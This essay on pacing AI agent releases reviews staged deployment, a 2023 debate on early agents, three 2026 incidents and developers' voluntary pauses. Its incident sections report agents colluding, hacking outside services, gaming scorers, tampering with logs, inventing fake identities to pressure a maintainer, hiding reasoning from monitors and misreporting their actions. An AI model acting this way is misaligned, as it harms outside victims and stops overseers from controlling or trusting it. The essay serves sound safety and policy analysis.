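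Embedded evaluators also reduce how long study delays release. A developer whose rivals are three months behind would lose its whole lead if it finished a model and then waited four months for outside assessment. If the assessors start while the model is still in training, most of those four months needn't delay release.

### Limited release and general release

Customers chosen for a trial use the agent on problems that nobody at the company has. A travel agency, for example, would try the holiday agent on group bookings, refunds and passengers with the same name. But a developer tends to choose customers it trusts, and a trial among security professionals or travel agents shows little about what criminals would do with the agent. Customers who know they are in a trial may also check the agent's work more carefully than the public would.

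A developer can start by giving chosen customers a less powerful agent than the one it later sells to everyone, and add powers as evidence comes in. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents that calls this approach "validated deployment". Under it, an organisation decides in advance what an agent must demonstrate before release and what would lead to the agent's withdrawal. The requirements are stricter for agents that have more autonomy, can do more things or work in more sensitive settings.

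In the first stage, the holiday agent might be allowed to search but not book. If it found suitable flights in 98% of trials, it could book with the user's approval. After 10,000 approved bookings with fewer than five serious errors, it could spend up to $200 without approval. If errors rose after an update, it would go back a stage. Amazon's cloud business has proposed a similar system, in which agents start under compulsory human supervision and automatically lose some freedom after a security alarm.

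Under the principle, the developer builds the tests, the organisation that uses the agent sets the requirements, and outside assessors check that the agent meets them in realistic conditions. They repeat the process for as long as the agent is in use. The weak point is that an organisation impatient to use an agent can set an easy test for it. The companion report also concedes that testing and release have fewer established methods than other stages of an agent's life.

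General release exposes the agent to people who want to abuse it and to circumstances nobody thought to simulate. It also gives users time to become less careful. Someone asked to approve an agent's payments probably reads each of the first ten but may approve the five-hundredth without looking. The companion report cites work by Google DeepMind on attackers who exploit this fatigue. The fatigue takes weeks of uneventful use to develop, so an afternoon with paid testers would be unlikely to reveal it.

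The developer can learn from what happens after general release only if it keeps monitoring the agents. If it sells access to the model, it can log what agents do, find what a hundred complaints have in common and correct the fault for everyone within days. It can do none of this with an open-weight model, so general release ends its study of that model.

### The case for releasing agents early

If some faults appear only in use, it may be best to let them appear while agents are too weak to do much harm. Several people argued this in 2023, for somewhat different reasons.

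Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, made the most careful version of this argument while advising ARC Evals (later METR) on how much to publish about what agents could do. Critics feared that such information would help companies build better agents. Christiano replied that faster progress in agents made from existing models was neutral for safety, or perhaps good.

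His first reason was that these agents are easy to follow. A person can read the plan that an agent such as AutoGPT writes, and the model chooses steps that it predicts a person would approve of. A good scaffold also lets a weaker model do a given task. Christiano thought weaker models were less likely to deceive anyone, so he preferred ability to come from the scaffold rather than from a bigger model.

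Christiano's second reason was the agent overhang that also worried Mowshowitz. Companies were spending billions of dollars on bigger models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, a small extra effort later could produce a sudden jump in capability. Improving agents early would leave fewer easy gains for later. Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow later progress by half a day, though he considered anything from zero to 0.9 of a day reasonable.

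Christiano thought time would be more valuable later, so losing a day now could be worthwhile even if it gained only half a day later. He expected that once AI is visibly dangerous, more researchers will work on the problem, they will have better models to study, and governments will take notice. If losing a day now gains *c* days later, and each of those is worth *v* times as much, the trade is worthwhile when *c* × *v* is greater than 1. His rough figure for *v* in technical research was 2, which makes the trade neutral if *c* is one half. He thought *v* could be considerably higher for government policy. If *c* is 0.2, *v* would have to be greater than 5.

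Christiano's last reason applied to information about agents rather than the agents themselves. A company that underestimates its model will protect it badly, and governments can't respond to abilities they don't know about. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of publishing such information were 5 to 10 times the harm from speeding up the field.

Mowshowitz argued for starting with weak models so that society would meet gradually more capable agents and have chances to notice and correct problems, instead of meeting very capable agents all at once. This mattered more to his case than how research effort adds up over time. His argument depends on people reacting to early failures.

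OpenAI defended gradual release on similar grounds in 2023. It argued that people and institutions need experience with weaker systems before stronger ones arrive, and that no laboratory can foresee every way the public will use or abuse a model. It also said it would change its approach if the dangers of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits.

These arguments support only limited conclusions. Christiano's argument applies to agents built from models that people can already use, and gives no reason to rush the release of a stronger model. Releasing a stronger model before anyone has made good use of the last one would increase the overhang. Christiano was ambivalent about faster progress in agents, and said he would strongly discourage anyone from pursuing it as a way to improve safety.

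### What Christiano's critics said

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, doubted that agents would stay easy to follow. He expected companies to train models directly on long, complicated tasks and reward whatever worked. The planning would then happen inside the model, where no one could read it. He also doubted that elaborate scaffolds helped much, and asked for one convincing case of a scaffold outperforming a well-written prompt. Another reader offered Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its creators had removed parts of the scaffold one at a time and found that several contributed to its performance. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would rely on training and keep the scaffold simple.

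Habryka was closer to right about training, since frontier developers now train models specifically to work as agents. Christiano also thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, which looks too optimistic given the cheating that Vaid describes.

Agents' written reasoning is useful for study as long as developers don't train against it. Agents in Vaid's experiments often wrote that cheating seemed acceptable because a teammate's cheat had been accepted. But Vaid also cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to read agents' reasoning and penalised the agents in training when it detected cheating. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.

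Another objection was that whether it helps to build an agent for study depends on what others would have built anyway. Trying something like ChaosGPT in a sealed environment first is plainly an improvement if hobbyists are about to build it, but a researcher who builds a better version when they aren't has added a danger. Nobody knows in advance which agents others will build, and companies may each build one because they expect the rest to.

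Others worried that if test scores were published, companies might compete for the highest score on tests of dangerous abilities. One reader suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models, without naming the model that achieved it. ARC Evals had already reported something similar, the number of agents that completed each task. Even Habryka thought that sharing what models could do was good on balance, so people disagreed much more sharply about building agents than about studying them.

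Mowshowitz's version cited AutoGPT as evidence that people wouldn't refrain from building agents. A simpler complaint about this version was that hardly anyone had asked them to refrain, and one reader noted that safety researchers had offered only feeble resistance.

### Would more time have helped in 2023?

Amodei accepts part of the case against early delay. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Amodei thinks such proposals made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and were incapable of serious deception or hacking. He compares studying their safety to learning about human psychology from bacteria.

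By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down, because models now misbehave in ways that resemble the dangers researchers worry about. This makes them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on safety research. He also argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, so developers who don't slow down will have less time to study each model.

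This view and Christiano's both imply that extra time is more useful once models are capable enough for researchers to learn something from studying them. Someone could therefore consistently have opposed a pause in 2023 and favour one now.

But Amodei underrates what could have been learned in 2023. ARC Evals was already testing GPT-4 and Claude as agents that year and learning where they failed. Booking agents were vulnerable to hidden instructions on web pages long before they were capable of scheming. Outside assessors and regulators needed years to get organised, and could have used the time even if researchers had learned little from the models. His argument is strongest for research on deception and long-term planning, which needs models that can do both.

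A developer could also use this argument to postpone slowing down indefinitely, since next year's models will be more instructive than this year's. Amodei avoids this problem by saying that the time to slow down has come. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a badly behaved group of agents could do damage on the scale of the whole internet.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that a year or two is far too short. He argues that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower progress, even with AI helping with the research, and he wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Neither he nor Amodei can point to a record of how quickly safety research makes AI safer, so their disagreement rests mostly on judgement. It also concerns systems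 far more advanced than a booking agent, and a developer might find a booking agent's main faults in weeks.

### When study is worth its cost

For ordinary products, a developer can calculate the trade-off between further study and earlier release. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new agent has a serious hidden fault, which would cause $200 million of harm after release. Each month of study has a 50% chance of finding the fault if it is there and previous months missed it. The first month is then worth 20% × 50% × $200 million, or $20 million. The second is worth $10 million, and the third $5 million. If waiting costs $6 million a month, the developer should study the agent for two months and then release it.

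If the fault would cause $2 billion of harm, the same calculation gives six months. A rival might catch up in three, so a developer acting alone could lose much of the benefit. Study is therefore easiest to justify and complete for faults that would cause moderate harm. For the largest faults, the developer needs more time than its lead allows.

The 50% chance that more study finds the fault drops towards zero when the model recognises the tests, or when the fault arises only among groups of agents and the testers run them one at a time. More months of the same study are then worth almost nothing, however great the possible harm, and the developer should change the method or move to a small limited release. The harm figure also depends on the product. If the developer can withdraw the agent and refund the victims, a missed fault does less harm and a shorter study is enough. This doesn't apply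 if the developer plans to publish the model's parameters, because it can't withdraw them afterwards.

Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that deployment should slow while such risks remain, but that the research needed to understand them should continue. This works for faults that threaten customers, but it doesn't help with a model that is dangerous in internal use, because the research itself creates exposure to the danger.

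*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to apply delay earlier. Companies would adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and none would pass a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. The delay would therefore end when researchers had learned enough, rather than on a fixed date.

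The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea and has published his company's figures, but thinks the measure has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems, so two models with the same loss could be very different agents.

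## Do incidents that kill no one give enough warning?

Companies are unlikely to accept limits like Pachocki's unless they agree that stronger agents are dangerous. In 2023, one reader of Seth Herd's post about AutoGPT thought an accident might persuade people before it was too late.

### A prediction from 2023

Herd had just seen ChaosGPT and was frightened by it. A reader replying to *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* saw a possible upside, because an agent made by looping calls to a company's model seemed more likely than other kinds of AI to cause a "fire alarm-y disaster" that people would contain and then take seriously.

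In the reader's example, a successor to AutoGPT hacks into a supercomputer cluster, or tricks IT staff by email, while pursuing some unrelated goal. It might also obtain more accounts and start copies of itself. It stops when OpenAI bans it from using the model. The public panics, and countries sign treaties against training larger models.

The prediction depended on where the model runs. OpenAI can cut off any agent that relies on its computers, so such an agent would have to defeat OpenAI before it could wipe out humanity. An agent built on an open-weight model has no such weakness, and could start new copies of itself without a company noticing. By the time it frightened people enough to serve as a warning, it might be too late to stop it. The reader didn't welcome either kind of disaster, but thought it good that the first one would probably be survivable.

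One reader asked whether anybody could tell that an AutoGPT agent was responsible for an incident. Another expected no new laws until something bad had happened, because most people would think "it's just a Chatbot" and comedians would mock any politician who disagreed.

### What a useful warning needs

An incident has to meet six conditions to give people a useful warning:

1. It comes before any irreversible harm.
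2. Somebody notices it.
3. Those who notice it tell the people who could act on it.
4. Investigators work out correctly why it happened.
5. Somebody changes what they do as a result.
6. The lesson still applies to stronger systems.

An incident that is likely to meet each condition can still be unlikely to meet all six. If it has an 80% chance of meeting each one, given that it has met the earlier ones, its chance of meeting all six is 26% (0.8⁶). At 90% each, the chance is 53%.

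Three non-fatal incidents came to light in the summer of 2026, and they did not all fail or succeed at the same steps.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously believed only one or two agents were involved.

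The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained some private data and got credentials for the company's messaging system, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also used four accounts on four other services. These were serious break-ins, but nobody was hurt, and the companies could repair the damage.

Hugging Face noticed first, stopped the activity on its own systems, and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 19 July, after agents had spent almost a week attacking OpenAI's internal network. That same day, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The 2023 reader had taken comfort from the idea that an agent would need to defeat OpenAI itself. Access to one cluster is far short of defeating the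 whole company, but the agents gained it before OpenAI began stopping the tests.

OpenAI was able to stop the research model behind most of the attack by deactivating and encrypting it (OpenAI, 2026), but it could have done this much sooner. In late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages and using the internet without permission. When agents overloaded an internal system in early July, the people who responded didn't know how important the earlier messages were. They rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

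OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The first explanation of why the agents broke in was wrong. On 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, it thought they had done so to steal the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that AI executives were demanding more detail, and OpenAI promised a technical report. That report came out on 26 August, alongside an outside investigation by two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agents had found a way to cheat on every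 task within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the automated scorer into accepting their cheating.

The agents had read online that the scorer would check how they found each answer. OpenAI says its version didn't check this, so the extra effort gained them nothing. The correction matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. Storing answers more securely could help against agents that steal them, but not against agents that already have them and are trying to deceive whatever judges their work.

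The investigation also found a more ordinary cause, which was that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely, which should help with other kinds of work too.

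The outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited their work to the week of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the later break-in on the company's own network. David Krueger of the University of Montreal objected that such researchers depend on the company's goodwill for future access (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The investigators still published findings embarrassing to OpenAI. For the wider incident, OpenAI says it worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models did on its own network and on Hugging Face's.

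### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later that month and handled it better. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most came from one agent's sustained effort, so they weren't 19 independent failures.

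In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to pressure one of them, who refused the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but said that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and by an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It published an account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

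In that account, AISI acknowledged that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, as was common in such tests. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to think no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions can't fully explain the misbehavior.

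AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that thinks it is playing a part in a simulation needs different training from one that knows it is deceiving a stranger. Until somebody settles this, the incident only partly meets the condition that it be correctly explained.

Even a well-disclosed incident can fail as a warning if people don't believe it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. A stunt is easier to believe of a company selling a model than of a government institute reporting its own mistakes.

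### The German wiki

The third incident began before the other two but became public last. DSEWiki is a 25-year-old German-language programming site that volunteers had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. In May and June 2026, agents turned it into a message board. Their task was an ordinary one, looking up facts on the web under time pressure, and they were meant to read websites without posting anything.

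collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, written by four researchers and published on 4 September, describes about 18,000 posts, most of them on DSEWiki, in which agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Chris (2026), in *KI-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal*, reports more than 3,700 agent names, though one agent could have used several. The main harm was the nuisance to the site's volunteers. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent responded by making a backup page with a name late in the alphabet.

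Computers linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the posts almost stopped the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI had found the message board and intervened. If they are right, somebody at the company knew about agents cooperating without permission 18 days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

OpenAI told the public nothing until the researchers and Reuters published the story. Raphael Satter of Reuters reports that company officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. According to Reuters, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, some OpenAI investigators wanted a wider inquiry, but colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) points out that the public found out only because outsiders had searched the open web.

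OpenAI said in its defence, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full, that the wiki incident resembled misbehaviour it had already described in its publications. It added that the field has no clear standard for reporting events that don't look like ordinary security breaches. This second point has some merit, because even the European code OpenAI has signed sets no deadline for this kind of event, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

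But the wiki incident, which OpenAI kept quiet about, ruled out the most comforting explanation for the Hugging Face attack. Readers could reasonably blame that attack on the test, since OpenAI had told its models to hack things and had switched off some safeguards. The agents on the wiki were only looking up facts. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this a definitive demonstration that the underlying task can be harmless.

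The table shows how long the public had to wait after the organisation running the agents saw the first signs.

| Incident | First signs | Public disclosure | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Late May | 21 July, by OpenAI | About 8 weeks |
| AISI's tests | 28 July | 4 August, by AISI | 1 week |
| German wiki | 21 June, judging by the visits | 4 September, by outside researchers | Nearly 11 weeks |

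OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack looks much better if the delay is counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, because it made this public the next day. By then another company had already announced the break-in. In the wiki incident, no outside victim was asking who was responsible, and OpenAI stayed silent.

### What the incidents changed

The clearest effects were inside the organisations involved. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to require monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also held back some of its training. It says it strengthened its safeguards because of both the attack and the abilities of its next model, Astra, so it might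 have made some of these changes without the attack.

AISI is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and staff now have to justify internet access each time. AISI is also checking past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

The wiki incident apparently led OpenAI to stop the agents in June. OpenAI did not promise to write rules for disclosing such events until September, the day after the researchers published. It had known the facts for weeks, so publicity must have prompted the promise.

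It is harder to say how much the incidents contributed to the calls for a slowdown. In his September essay proposing one, Amodei gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and the fact that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He would presumably have had the second reason even if no agent had left its test. *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch and Martínez, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, mentions a high-profile resignation as well as the security incidents. The attack was probably an important cause of the calls, but this sequence of events doesn't show whether it would have been enough by itself.

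Two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. When the wiki story came out, he promised hearings if his party won the House of Representatives in November. But Casar had already been pushing for stricter regulation, as had Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who joined in the criticism, so the incidents gave them a better argument but didn't change their minds. No country has signed the kind of treaty the 2023 reader imagined.

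Nolan reports that OpenAI, meanwhile, was rolling out Astra, its next model, in early September, although the company's own evaluations had found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. The monitoring that OpenAI says would have caught the July attack depends on reading a model's written reasoning, so one of the main fixes from the incident may work less well on Astra.

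### Did the agents go "rogue"?

People talked a lot that summer about AI agents going "rogue". In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), the technology writer Glyn Moody objects that the word treats software as a person and obscures many important issues. The word can also affect whether people learn the right lesson, because a company whose agent has "gone rogue" sounds like a victim. But people at OpenAI and AISI chose the tasks, switched off safeguards and decided how closely to watch, and most of AISI's remedies are to make those choices differently.

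But the way people set up the tests doesn't explain everything. Nobody told AISI's agent to invent fake people. At OpenAI, some agents saw the message board and declined to take part, one of them because the attack was "clearly unethical". Agents in the same conditions behaved differently, so something about how the models reason must matter too.

Moody's article also describes all three incidents as escapes from a sealed test environment. But AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they didn't escape. A company that mistook the incident for an escape might strengthen its containment but still give its agents the same internet access.

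### Would stronger agents do more damage?

Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack just because it did little economic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents that misbehave to a similar degree could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under an attacker's control. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to keep growing as models improve.

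This is a worry about the future, and he gives no calculation behind the dates. It assumes that models will become much better at hacking within a year, that developers won't make them much better behaved in the meantime, and that defenders won't keep up. However, Hugging Face used its own AI agents to help detect and stop the attack.

The assumption about behaviour is the most doubtful. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would attack computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software can reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. But if a company ran 100 times as many agents, a 100-fold lower rate would produce just as many attacks as before. OpenAI also ran this test after it knew what to look for.

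Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. This supports Amodei's general point, though not his timetable. He runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he has a reason to emphasise OpenAI's failures. But he says less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too, and most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's tests came from an Anthropic model.

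### Why the next warning may be harder to see

Stronger agents may hide what they do. All three incidents showed signs of concealment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions to fool the scorer. AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. Agents on the wiki used the administrator's name for some of their edits. None of this kept the incidents secret for good, but a more capable agent trying to fool human investigators might leave much less evidence. Krueger says many people in AI around San Francisco are asking whether this is the last warning shot.

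Incidents can also become routine. In its first statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI predicted that such events would become more common. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases in which agents at the major AI companies acted against their developers' or users' intentions. METR wants companies to log every case and investigate the worst ones in depth. Without such a log, people may stop paying attention just as the incidents become more serious. OpenAI said it did not disclose the wiki incident because it was similar to earlier ones, which suggests that attention is already fading.

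Some harms may occur without a smaller version happening first. Suppose that non-fatal incidents of a given type are *r* times as common as disasters of that type, that both happen at random, and that each incident has a chance *q* of giving a useful warning. The chance that a useful warning comes before the first disaster is then *rq*/(1 + *rq*). Setting *q* to 26%, the figure from the six conditions, gives the following results.

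| Non-fatal incidents per disaster | Chance of a useful warning first |
|---|---|
| 100 | 96% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 1 | 21% |

Break-ins by agents probably belong near the top of the table. Agents attempt many small ones and most do limited damage, so waiting for an incident is a reasonable way to learn about hacking. An agent that helped someone release a dangerous virus would belong near the bottom. Waiting is a terrible way to learn about pandemics, because a failed attempt might leave no trace and a successful one could be the first that anybody heard of.

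The numbers are invented, and the formula treats warnings as independent. In practice, a company that conceals one incident may well conceal the next, which makes the real chances worse. If companies always reported the incidents they noticed, *q* would rise from 26% to about 33%, and the chance in the middle row would rise from 72% to 77%.

The 2023 reader was right that the first frightening incidents would be survivable and that companies would be able to switch off the models, but expected the incidents to come from hobbyists' cheap agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and AISI's agents were taking part in a safety test. A longer wait before general release would not have prevented either incident. Two of the three incidents happened during the sort of testing that a delay is meant to allow, so a developer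 that wants to study an agent carefully also has to contain and watch it.

None of these incidents involved an open-weight model that nobody can switch off, which is the reader's greater fear. OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach comparable abilities soon. If they stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the gap that Barry measured, then in early 2027 they will match the best models on sale in July 2026. An incident involving a company-hosted model therefore leaves only about half a year to prepare for similar agents that nobody can switch off. If the company took 11 weeks to disclose the incident, as happened with the wiki, about 40% of that time would pass before anyone else could start preparing.

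## What did developers' own delays in 2026 achieve?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced voluntary delays at different stages, from the first day of training to general release.

| Company | What waits | How long | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of unreleased models | Two weeks in August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
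| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Two incidents, including the UK institute's tests |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | It exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | To let safeguards keep up with the models |
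| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to help build stronger ones | 14 days per model | To try out a speed limit |

### Two pauses after the July incidents

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Two weeks later, Anthropic said it had done something similar. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares what the two companies did.

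OpenAI and Anthropic both built software to detect misbehavior by agents as it happens. OpenAI added the monitoring with a 30-minute limit on severe alerts. Anthropic's system scans a model's actions as it works, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the pause, so that move was not a result of the pause.

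A company can switch off internet access without stopping its training. The pause mainly reduced the number of agents running unprotected while engineers built the protection. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. But he said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing, and he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

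Neither company lost much ground to the other, because both stopped at around the same time. They did so because both had incidents in the same month, though the result looks like the mutual restraint of a stag hunt. Roon, a popular pseudonymous commentator on AI, welcomed the pauses and added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

The pauses had no visible effect on what customers could buy. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, weeks after its pause. A pause in training delays later models but doesn't prevent a developer from selling one it has already finished.

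### The model OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission. She said it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

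If a user asked a holiday agent with both faults to compare hotels, it might book one with a card saved in the browser and report that it had only compared prices, leaving the user to learn of the booking from the bank.

OpenAI found these faults in its own tests, before any customer used the model. So closed tests can still catch serious misbehaviour, even though models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that it was peculiar to debate the decision, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

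His comparison also limits what we can conclude about restraint from this case. An agent that exceeds its permissions and gives false reports is a bad product, and OpenAI would have had to deal with the complaints. A harder test would be a model that served its customers well but endangered other people. OpenAI also had other models to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before.

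OpenAI kept releasing models after the cancellation. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on updated versions of the two smaller models, came out on 7 October. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers another new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on 26 October. No open-weight developer overtook OpenAI while it waited. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, but that model only scored as well as a Claude model had at the start of September.

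OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model for the hardest projects. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November. Customers therefore got a stronger Astra two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

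It is less clear that OpenAI had fixed the faults. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the company's findings. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is close to the dishonesty that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

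GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for ability to improve AI. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet, which may limit the harm a misbehaving model can do. Mowshowitz still takes the similar alignment scores as a sign that alignment has got worse, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

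These comparisons are all with GPT-6 Astra. They suggest that OpenAI reversed most of the decline it had seen in GPT-6.1 Astra, but they don't show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than that cancelled model. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Outsiders don't know exactly where that bar was, so they can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met it.

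### What Anthropic announced in November

Anthropic's next delay was to pretraining, the first stage of training for its upcoming model. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had moved pretraining from November to January. The delay was not a response to an incident. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its parameters, and that it was acting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

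Security work is a good use of a delay because anyone who steals a model's parameters needs no time to catch up, and the developer can no longer hold the model back. But six weeks is short for this kind of work, and it is too early to judge the results. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Customers can still use all the existing Claude models.

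In recent months, Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that build its models to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 others are now following from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning (a later stage of training, in which the model learns by trial and error) and inference (running finished models). Nolan adds that they include several senior leaders.

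These transfers may matter more than the six-week delay. The delay could end in January, but people who stay in their new jobs for a year will do almost nine times as much safety work as they could in six weeks. The teams they left will also have fewer people to build the next model.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The pause will last until the company has better misuse filters, which screen requests and answers for things such as help with making weapons.

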